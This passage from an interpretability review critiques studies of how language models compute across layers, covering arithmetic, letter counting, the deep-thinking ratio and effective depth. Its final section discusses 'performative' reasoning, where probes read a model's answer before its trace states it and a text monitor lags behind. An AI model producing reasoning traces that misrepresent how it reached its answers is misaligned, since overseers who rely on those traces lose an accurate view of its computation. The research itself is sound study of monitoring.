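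Their other check on the early layers is weaker. They found much the same probe results for formulas with a subtraction, and inferred that the layers were evaluating the formula and not just collecting numbers to add. But in the formulas they describe, the minus sign comes just before the last number, and the probe read the model's state earlier, at the second plus sign. The model can't attend to later text, so that state could not have depended on the minus sign.

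The researchers also tested whether the model uses the totals. They stopped every token after the first plus sign from attending to the first number, so information about it could reach the answer only through the plus sign. Qwen-72B still solved some sums, but far fewer than before. Some information seems to pass from sign to sign, but the result doesn't show how much the model normally relies on this route.

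### A sum that waits for the last token

Later work found that one model doesn't need running totals, at least in short sums. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave the 32-layer Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers between 0 and 100. They replaced each token's state with an average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", for instance, they replaced the state at "42" with its average across many sums starting with 42. That average contains the number 42 and the fact that the task is addition, but nothing about 20 or 15, so it can't hold a running total.

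Llama-3-8B could still do the sums with this replacement in its first 15 layers, but its accuracy collapsed when the researchers extended the replacement to the sixteenth. They then also restricted attention so that, after the first 15 layers, only the last token could attend to the other positions, and only for two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the sums it had solved when intact. With the logit lens, the correct answer was often among the top three tokens from around layer 24.

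For short sums in this model, that is good support for the summary. The early layers need only process each number separately, and the calculation can take place entirely at the last token in the second half of the stack. The experiment shows that this is sufficient, but the intact model may do more. For example, Llama-3-8B could form running totals without using them. Qwen-72B is also much larger, and many of its sums were longer, so both studies may be right about their own models. The pared-down model does not handle arithmetic in general. On simple word problems and Python code, it solved at most 2% of what the intact model could.

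Larger numbers add a further difficulty, because models such as Qwen3 split them into single digits and write the leftmost digit first. To write the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the model has to know what it will carry from columns it hasn't yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, describe this with a quantity they call the carry potential. Each column to the right contributes its sum, divided by 10 for the nearest column, 100 for the next, and so on:

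carry potential = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some noise and then rounds. A small error at 1.51 doesn't change the carry, but at 0.98 it can produce a carry of 1 instead of 0, which makes the digit one too high.

In tests of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, wrong digits tended to occur where the final state lay between the regions for two neighbouring digits. When the model was about to write a wrong digit, probes could recover both that digit and the correct one, even in the last layer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports the same for simpler additions. So a deeper layer may contain the right value and still predict a wrong one.

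### Letter counts that get lost

The failure is much more common when models count letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

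Yet a linear probe on the last token of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including for words it hadn't seen in training. To find where the count was lost, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before each attention and MLP step and measured

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

They averaged the gap over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. It grew sharply at the end of the stack, and they attribute the growth to a few components:

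| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4% | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| MLP in the last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

Datta and colleagues call these components "negative circuits" that suppress the correct count. The Qwen figures are hard to reconcile with their statement that the last layer as a whole raises the probability of the usual wrong answer by about 30%. The larger and instruction-tuned models had similar profiles.

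The gap is a poor measure of suppression because it can grow even if nothing reduces the probability of the correct answer. If the correct count's probability stays at 2% while the wrong count's rises from 5% to 45% in the last layer, the gap grows from 3 to 43 percentage points. It was also bound to be positive at the end because the researchers looked only at wrong answers. The gap does reliably show that the late layers turn a weak preference for a wrong answer into a strong one.

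Activation patching gives more direct evidence. Datta and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on a prompt with one letter or word changed, then replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on the original prompt. This should move the model back towards the original answer, but patching one late attention head moved it 10% to 15% away from that answer.

Some of the loss happens earlier, as the count is carried to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The probe's accuracy at that token was consistently below 80%, and no single attention head specialised in carrying the count there. The late layers therefore often work with a degraded count, and some of them then favour a default answer over it. In either case, the later layers don't bring the model closer to the right number.

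### What written steps change

In all of these experiments, the model had to answer immediately. An unwritten result that forms at layer 30 of one position can affect later positions only from layer 31 upwards, which leaves few layers for further calculation. A written result doesn't have this limit, because later passes process it from the first layer.

Take the invented equation 3x + 8 = 20, and assume that each number is one token.

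| Text so far | Next token | Calculation left for the layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3x + 8 = 20, so x = | 4 | Subtract 8 from 20, then divide by 3 |
| 3x + 8 = 20, so 3x = | 12 | Subtract 8 from 20 |
| 3x + 8 = 20, so 3x = 12, so x = | 4 | Divide 12 by 3 |

In the first row, the model has written no steps. Unless it takes a shortcut, such as trying small values of x, some layer has to produce 12 before a later layer can divide it by 3. A readout might show 12 in the middle layers and 4 near the top, much as Claude Opus 4.5 went through 21, 42 and 49 when it calculated without writing.

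The other two rows split the same solution over several passes. In one pass the model has to choose subtraction and carry it out, and in another it has to do the same with division. Between them, the text holds the 12 and the words "so 3x =", which specify the next calculation, though the model had to choose those words in earlier passes. We expect 12 to rise in the readout at one position and 4 at a later one, perhaps in similar layers. The summary can then describe a single step, but it is misleading about the whole solution, and studies of longer traces do find that later steps don't use later layers.

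*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) compared how the open model DeepSeek V3 solves problems with and without written steps. The problems were chains of equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?", which gives the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. The researchers averaged logit-lens readouts over 500 problems in each condition. Without written steps, the whole chain appeared at the answer position, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

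In a third condition, the prompt had 25 meaningless dots between the question and the answer. The values appeared across the dots, in the same order of depth as in the single pass. So adding positions wasn't enough to make the computation look like a written solution. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one kind of task and doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms.

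Kudo, Aoki and colleagues found similar evidence with probes in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and tracked when each variable's value became readable. The models mostly worked out these values while writing the solution, rather than while reading the question.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a simpler experiment that needs no access to the hidden states. The model was stopped after each step and made to answer immediately. It was right 1.5% of the time with no steps, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete solution. On these problems, the model clearly couldn't work out the whole solution in the passes before it started writing.

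How much of the calculation happens in the written reasoning depends on the problem. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to reason step by step, the correct answer was often the top word in its hidden states before it had written any reasoning. This happened on 89% to 92% of questions that required only recall and 39% to 63% of those that required several steps. In ordering puzzles, the answer emerged only as the model wrote its last steps.

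### From arithmetic to algebra

When a model answers a short calculation directly and correctly, the inputs usually become readable first and the result becomes the top prediction late, as the summary says. But the early layers can contain more than symbols, as the sums in Qwen-72B suggest, and the late layers can predict a wrong value even when a probe still finds the right one.

Researchers have tested symbolic algebra much less, and the clearest results come from small models trained for it. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) analyses a model that adds variables, such as x91 + x88 + x55, and gives the remainder after division by 23. Attention in the first layer identifies the variables in the equation, and attention in the second layer retrieves their values from earlier equations. The last MLP computes the sum. This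 matches the summary almost perfectly, but each variable has a numerical value, so the final step is still arithmetic.

In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), the symbols have no fixed meaning, and models have to work out how they behave from the examples in the prompt. The models learned to manipulate the symbols directly and didn't develop the geometric representations of numbers that researchers have found elsewhere. The paper concludes that the strategy depends on the structure of the task. A layer order found for addition may therefore not hold for rearranging an equation.

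Testing that in a large reasoning model would also require a different readout, because the intermediate results of algebra are expressions such as 3x or 20 − 8. These take several tokens, so they can't appear as one entry in a ranking of the vocabulary, as an arithmetic result like 12 often can.

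## Do harder problems and better answers use more of the layers?

Two lines of research have tested whether models use more of their layers on harder problems and whether using more of them goes with better answers, and their results seem to conflict. In one, reasoning models were more accurate when a larger share of their tokens settled in the last layers. In the other, models used their layers in much the same way for hard problems as for easy ones, and the second half of the layers mostly adjusted the next-token prediction.

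### Late-settling tokens and accuracy

The result on accuracy comes from Chen and colleagues, who propose the deep-thinking ratio as a better measure of a model's effort than the length of its trace. The ratio is the share of tokens whose predictions settle in the last layers.

They tested eight model variants. Six were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Each variant answered every question 25 times.

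For each variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the samples by deep-thinking ratio, split them into five equal bins, and calculated the Pearson correlation between ratio and accuracy across the bins. This correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. They did the same for trace length and for several measures of confidence. The best confidence measure was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's output distributions are, on average, from giving every token the same probability.

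Over all 32 combinations, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the deep-thinking ratio, 0.605 for self-certainty and −0.594 for length. Longer traces were therefore usually less accurate. Averaging the eight variants separately for each benchmark gives a more uneven picture. The last column reverses the sign for length, so that it shows how well shortness predicts accuracy:

| Benchmark | Deep-thinking ratio | Self-certainty | Shortness |
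|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively in only two combinations, both on AIME 2024 (−0.192 for gpt-oss-20b at medium and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking). Shortness correlated negatively in three, all with gpt-oss-120b at its low setting. Without that variant, shortness averages 0.75 and the deep-thinking ratio 0.68, so the ratio's overall lead depends on one variant out of eight. Chen and colleagues object that shortness is only a pattern someone noticed afterwards, not a measure of thinking. The low-setting results partly support this objection, since the ratio still correlated positively there.

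### What five bins can hide

A correlation over five bins doesn't measure how much accuracy rises. If the bins are evenly spaced, accuracies of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% give a correlation of exactly 1, and so do 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Averaging within bins also removes most of the variation between individual samples, so the deep-thinking ratio may be a much weaker predictor of whether a single trace is correct than the correlation of 0.687 suggests.

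Five points can also line up by chance. For five pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, the correlation is above 0.878 about 2.5% of the time. The deep-thinking ratio's correlation exceeded this value in 12 of the 32 combinations, when chance would produce about one. The combinations aren't independent, because 24 of them come from two sets of model weights, but chance is unlikely to explain so many high correlations. The individual values are less reliable. For gpt-oss-120b at medium on HMMT 2025, for example, the paper reports 0.941 in one place and 0.895 in another.

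A more serious problem is that the bins combine samples from different questions. Easy questions tend to get short, correct traces, and hard ones tend to get long traces that are often wrong. If the ratio is higher in short traces, it will rise with accuracy across the bins even if it doesn't differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

The two sample solutions that Chen and colleagues print answer the same geometry problem from AIME 2025. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a deep-thinking ratio of 19.0%. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and it ends with the model guessing 207 when the answer is 293. The ratio measures how densely deep-thinking tokens occur, not the total effort. The wrong solution contains about 3,850 of these tokens, while the correct one contains about 710. If each one represents a unit of hard thinking, the model did about five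 times as much hard thinking in the wrong solution.

Length can even reverse the sign of a result, as Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found with another measure in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They tracked the hidden state at a fixed layer from token to token, and divided the straight-line distance between its start and end points by the length of the path it took. Without a correction for length, harder problems appeared to produce less direct paths. Harder problems get longer traces, and a longer path is almost bound to be less direct. After the researchers corrected for length, harder problems had the more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. The deep-thinking ratio needs a similar check, which the correlations reported for it don't include.

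At least one signal in the hidden states passes such a check. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change it most. In reasoning models, these movements were larger for correct solutions to mathematics problems than for incorrect ones. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the measure still predicted correctness among traces of similar length. The difference was weaker on GPQA-Diamond and on subjects such as history and law. The length-matched result makes it more plausible that hidden states contain information about correctness beyond length, but the measure does not measure when a prediction settles.

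### Voting after fifty tokens

A voting experiment avoids the problem of mixed questions because it compares samples of the same question. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model answer a question many times and take the most frequent answer. Chen and colleagues started 48 samples per question, calculated the deep-thinking ratio of the first 50 tokens of each, and stopped the half with the lowest ratios. The other 24 ran to the end and voted. These are the accuracies for gpt-oss-120b at medium, in percent:

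| Samples that vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| Half with the highest deep-thinking ratio | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Half with the highest self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Shortest half | 87.3 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 |

On AIME 2025, the selective vote used about 155,000 tokens per problem instead of 308,000. With the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the selective vote matched full voting on AIME 2024 and scored 2 to 3 points higher on the other benchmarks.

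Any rule that stops half of the samples early would give most of the saving. Measuring what the ranking adds would require a comparison with a vote among 24 randomly chosen samples, which the published tables don't include. The gains in accuracy are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 2 points correspond to 0.6 of a problem, averaged over ten trials. A second table in the paper gives 90.0% instead of 92.7% for full voting on the same benchmark, a difference larger than the 2-point gain.

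The experiment helps rule out length as the explanation for the voting result. The reported token usage implies that the 24 selected samples averaged about 6,400 tokens, the same as all 48, so selecting by the ratio of the first 50 tokens did not just favor short traces.

It is much less clear what the ratio was measuring. Fifty tokens are less than 1% of an average trace, and in the printed solutions the model has barely begun to restate the problem by then. Each token also changes the ratio by 2 percentage points, so the ranking depends on a few tokens and probably has many ties. If the ratio measured how hard the model was working on the problem, a longer sample of the trace should give a better ranking. But on AIME 2025, accuracy was 94.7% with 50 tokens, between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000, and 94.0% with the whole trace. Something about how a trace opens may be related to its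 success, but these results don't connect it to effort on the difficult steps.

### Another distance, another setting

Chen and colleagues also varied how they defined the ratio. With gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort on GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose with the ratio at every starting point they tried for the late band, from 80% to 95% of the depth. It rose less clearly when they lowered the distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.25.

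The choice of distance matters far more. These are the correlations with accuracy for gpt-oss-120b at medium:

| Distance between a layer and the last layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence between the predictions | −0.698 | 0.409 |
| Cosine distance between the hidden states | 0.633 | 0.172 |

The relationship on AIME 2025 reverses when the KL divergence is used. Chen and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, and suggest that the KL divergence can become artificially small because early layers spread their predictions over many tokens. That explanation doesn't fit their formula very well. If the final layer gives "13" a probability of 1 and an early layer gives all 201,088 tokens the same probability, the KL divergence is 17.6 bits, which is very large.

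The threshold may partly explain the reversal. The researchers used the same settings for all three distances, but a threshold of 0.5 isn't equally strict for each. When the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer has to give that token a probability of about 29% to count as settled by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and about 71% by the KL divergence, using base-2 logarithms. The KL version therefore counts more tokens as settling late. A fairer comparison would choose each threshold so that the same share of tokens counted as deep. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the reversal comes from the distance or the threshold, but either way the positive result depends on a choice that has little to do with thinking.

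The deep-thinking ratio also falls when gpt-oss-120b is given a higher reasoning setting, even though accuracy on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond rises. The weights are identical and only the instruction in the prompt changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher settings the model spreads its computation over more tokens, each of which needs less revision in the late layers. The extra tokens also lower the ratio by increasing its denominator. This fits the arithmetic experiments, in which writing out an intermediate result left less for a single pass to do. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always mean more thinking, and Chen and colleagues warn that the ratio might not be comparable between models or between settings of one model.

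### Tests by other researchers

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied the deep-thinking measure to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They looked for tokens whose last hidden state had an unusually strong statistical relationship to the model's representation of the correct answer. On average, 82% of these tokens were also deep-thinking tokens, and the researchers conclude that the tokens most important to the reasoning also need the most computation. They did not test whether the ratio predicts accuracy, so their work doesn't replicate the main result.

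Whether 82% is high depends on how many tokens settle late overall. If 80% of all tokens did, a random selection would score almost as well. Yauw and colleagues write that the measure "fires on too many tokens" to be informative on its own. This is probably partly because they required a prediction to stay close to the final one in every later layer, whereas Chen and colleagues count the first time it comes close. The answer-related tokens that Yauw and colleagues found also changed with a smoothing setting, from mostly punctuation and spaces with little smoothing to words such as "So" and "Let" with more.

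The data in *When Shallow Wins*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), don't support the "depth–accuracy paradox" it claims. Two of the three quantities combined in the paper's depth score are nearly fixed by definition. The share of layers with above-median activity is always about half, and the share with the largest changes is always about a quarter. More than 90% of responses had scores within 0.01 of each other, and the correlation between the score and correctness was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

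### What the second half of the stack does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) present the opposing evidence. They asked whether models use extra layers to build new results out of earlier ones or just spread the same work over more layers. They ran most of their experiments on the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, and repeated many of the experiments on other Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen3 models.

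They began by comparing what each layer adds to the residual stream with what is already there. Relative to the size of the stream, the additions were fairly steady in the first half and much smaller in the second, except in the last few layers. The researchers also measured the direction of each addition using cosine similarity:

similarity_l = (u · h) / (‖u‖ ‖h‖)

Here h is the state entering layer *l* and u is the vector that the layer adds. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it erases existing content, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens existing content. Most layers in the first half of Llama-3.1-70B had negative values, apart from an early positive stretch, and the values abruptly turned positive near the middle. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a rough guide, because a layer can erase one thing and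 write another in the same step.

To get causal evidence, Csordás and colleagues ran a text through the model twice, once normally and once skipping a layer by passing the state through it unchanged. They measured how much this affected what later layers added to the state and what the model predicted. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain position and measured the effects only on later tokens.

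| Skipped layer | Later layers, all positions | Next-token prediction | Predictions at later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | Strong effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| In the second half | Weak effect | Strong effect | Very weak effect |

Skipping a late layer changes the token the model is about to predict. But the late layers depend little on each other, and later tokens make little use of what they add, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens showed a change at about the same depth, with its distribution moving steadily closer to the final one from the middle onward and more of its top five tokens matching the final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the next-token distribution and does not compute results for reuse.

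The logit lens often fails to decode early layers, so the lens result alone would be weak evidence. The skipping experiments don't have this problem, but Qwen3-32B was an exception in them. Its early layers seemed to work independently and mostly collect information, which the model began to combine across positions only around layer 40 of 64.

### Do harder problems reach deeper layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps within one pass, a later step has to happen in a later layer, so the numbers needed only for that step should affect the answer until a later layer. Csordás and colleagues tested this with *residual erasure*, which replaces one token's state at one layer with an average state that contains nothing specific to the problem. They then checked whether the answer changed. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens, including those needed only for later steps, affected the answer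 until about the middle of the Llama models. Qwen3 models used more layers, but again about the same number for every step. The results were less clear for questions that required two facts.

This test shows when the model stops using a token's own state, which may be before it finishes the calculation. In Mamidanna and colleagues' pared-down Llama-3-8B, for example, the last token received the numbers in the middle layers, and the model computed the sum only after that. Erasing the input tokens after this transfer would have no effect, even though the model had not yet computed the sum.

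The researchers also calculated a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by importance:

depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l, summed over all layers l

The importance e_l measures how much skipping layer *l* affects later tokens. In an invented model with four layers, importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a depth score of 2.0. If a harder problem shifted importance toward the upper layers, giving 2, 2, 3 and 3, the score would rise to 2.7.

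The scores were about the same across all difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of connected facts. This held for the Llama and Qwen3 models tested, with 20 examples per level. Samples this small could miss a small effect. The scores could also be flat because a model fails on the questions with the most steps, in which case there would be no deep computation to find.

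Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, so the architecture doesn't prevent this. Additional arithmetic training had little effect on a Llama model already trained on general text, changing only how it processed the last one or two tokens before the answer. Ordinary training may therefore encourage models to use their layers in a fixed way.

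Newer models may also differ. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated without writing any steps, its intermediate results appeared one after another well into the second half of its layers, and replacing them changed the answer. The experiments on Llama and Qwen3 show that those models don't normally form such chains of intermediate results, but they don't rule out that language models can.

Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers generally scored higher, even after they accounted for width. To see what the extra layers do, they trained linear maps that predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up the small model best predicted a layer halfway up the large one. This suggests that the larger model does similar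 computation in smaller steps, although they tested only one pair of models.

### Does reasoning training change the depth?

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares reasoning models with the models they were made from, which Csordás and colleagues did not do. It covers twelve Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size has a starting model, a reasoning model made by training the starting model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and a standard instruction-following model. The starting models at the two smaller sizes were already specialised in mathematics. The tasks are HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and AIME 2024.

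They estimated each model's *effective depth*, the layer after which it mostly refines its output, in three ways. One is the layer where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens: the layer where its KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its highest value, and the layer where more than 30% of its top five tokens match the final top five. They then divided by the number of layers. These are the results for the models with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers:

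| Measure | Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Starting model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| KL divergence | Reasoning model | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top-five overlap | Starting model | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top-five overlap | Reasoning model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Cosine similarity | Starting model | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cosine similarity | Reasoning model | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

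The difference between 0.86 and 0.89 corresponds to a single layer. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model's KL ratio was equal to or slightly lower than the starting model's on every task. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models get better results from longer solutions, not from deeper computation for each token.

The three measures give different effective depths. In the 7B reasoning model, the effective depth is 61% of the way up the layers by cosine similarity and about 90% by the logit lens. The measures can also be unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The KL ratio of the 1.5B reasoning model is 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME 2024. Taken literally, the GSM8K ratio would mean that the model finishes most of its work by the second of its 28 layers. More likely, the divergence dipped briefly below half its maximum at that layer, so the rule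 selected that layer.

Some models also show small increases with difficulty, which the overall conclusion leaves out. The KL ratio of the 1.5B starting model rises from 0.75 on HellaSwag to 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.86 on AIME 2024, a difference of three layers. The increase from HellaSwag to AIME 2024 is one or two layers in the 14B models and zero in the 32B models. HellaSwag is everyday prose while the other two benchmarks are mathematics, so even a consistent increase might reflect the kind of text rather than its difficulty.

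Reasoning training can change a model's hidden states without changing its effective depth. After correcting for length, Gjølbye and colleagues found that the hidden states of all six reasoning models they tested took more direct paths from token to token on harder programming problems. The median correlation between difficulty and directness was 0.41, compared with −0.04 in the matching models without reasoning training. The difference was smaller in mathematics and nearly absent in logic. These findings fit the idea that reasoning training mainly affects how a calculation unfolds along the text.

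### Why the two results can both be true

Chen and colleagues compare samples from the same model and benchmark, while Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues compare averages between easy and hard tasks. A pattern among samples may not appear among tasks. Similarly, the deep-thinking ratio rises with accuracy within one reasoning setting but falls when the setting is raised.

An average can also hide differences between tokens. Suppose that in a 36-layer model, tokens that settle late do so at layer 33 and all others settle at layer 20. The average settling depth would be 21.8 in a text with a deep-thinking ratio of 14% and 22.5 in one with a ratio of 19%. Chen and colleagues' correct and incorrect sample solutions would then differ by less than one layer on average, too little to show up reliably in measures that report whole layers. Within each text, a token after an equals sign could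 still settle much later than the word "and".

Late settling can also occur if the late layers only refine the prediction. Suppose that at some layer "13" leads every other token in gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary by 10 points, which gives it a probability of 10%. If the remaining layers just raise the lead to 14 points, the Jensen-Shannon distance from a final prediction that gives "13" a probability of 100% falls from 0.76 to 0.08. The token would count as deep-thinking even though "13" ranked first all along and the late layers computed nothing new.

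However, "refinement" can include calculation. If the late layers add two numbers at the last position and the model writes down the sum, it can use the sum from the text when processing later tokens, without those layers' earlier hidden states. Skipping the layers would change the next token but have little direct effect on later ones, which is the pattern Csordás and colleagues found. Their results make long chains of dependent steps in the second half of the layers unlikely for the models they tested, but a single late step could still be part of the solution.

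Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by skipping or replacing late layers only at deep-thinking tokens and comparing the effect with that of the same change at other tokens of similar uncertainty. The top-ranked token should usually stay the same if the late layers merely strengthen an existing prediction, but the model should write wrong numbers if those layers do the calculation.

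## Can the final answer be read before the trace states it?

The deep-thinking ratio and effective depth describe how a model arrives at its next token. Researchers have also searched the hidden states for the model's final answer. *Answer commitment* is the point in the trace after which this answer can be read from the hidden states and no longer changes. If commitment comes early, the rest of the trace may be unnecessary, and it would be a misleading record of how the model reached its answer.

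### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of finding the answer partway through a trace. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly require recall, while those in GPQA-Diamond require several steps of reasoning about graduate-level science.

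An *attention probe* takes one layer's hidden states at every token so far, gives each token a learned weight, and predicts an answer option from the weighted combination. The researchers trained one probe per layer on MMLU traces cut off at random points, with the model's own final answer as the target. They applied the same probes to GPQA-Diamond. In *forced answering*, they cut off the trace, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. For the *text monitor*, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and either named the option the reasoning model seemed to favour or replied "N/A".

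The best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time on MMLU, averaged over positions in the trace. A linear probe given only one token's state was right 32% of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time. The answer is therefore not readable at every token, and it could be missing from most columns of a layer-by-layer grid even if some earlier tokens held it.

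On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To put a number on this, the researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace:

| Difference in slope, probe vs. monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
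| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer at about the same rate as the hidden states. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU "performative" because the model keeps deliberating in the text after its answer can be read from the hidden states. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much sharper in DeepSeek-R1 than in gpt-oss-120b.

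Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. On an easy question, anyone who knows the subject could predict the model's answer from the question alone, but the monitor wasn't allowed to. A fairer comparison would let the monitor solve the question.

Han and colleagues used the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 MMLU questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time, so it was picking up the model's answer rather than solving the question. It also did far better than its baseline before the trace had referred to any option by letter.

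On their logic puzzles, by contrast, a probe on single states did no better than chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion. It was right 39% of the time four tokens before and 86% one token before. As in their comparison of two probes on these puzzles, a high score may mean only that the model is about to write the answer.

### Backtracking and stopping early

If the probe tracks something the model uses, its confidence should be related to signs of doubt in the text. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 20 marked steps per thousand, compared with 45 in the other traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the corresponding rates were 53 and 96.

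Visible doubt was about half as common when the probe was confident throughout. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that steps showing doubt occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The high-confidence questions were probably also easier, which would reduce backtracking whatever the probe measured.

Within a trace, signs of reconsideration in the text, such as "Wait", don't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after the probe's leading probability had shifted by 20 percentage points, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. The results for gpt-oss-120b differed from both, and all of these results depended on the chosen window and threshold.

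An accurate probe can still save computation, because a system can stop the trace once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and output the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, they report that a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, each keeping 97% of the original accuracy.

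### Is the answer already in the question's tokens?

If an answer is readable when the trace begins, the model may have found it while reading the question. The hidden states at the question's tokens can test this because they can't depend on anything the model writes afterwards. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any token before the reasoning began.

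This rule gives each answer hundreds or thousands of chances to appear, so the researchers also applied it to plausible wrong answers. When a question had several of these, they used the one the lens ranked highest.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable, logit lens | Readable, J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | At most 5% |
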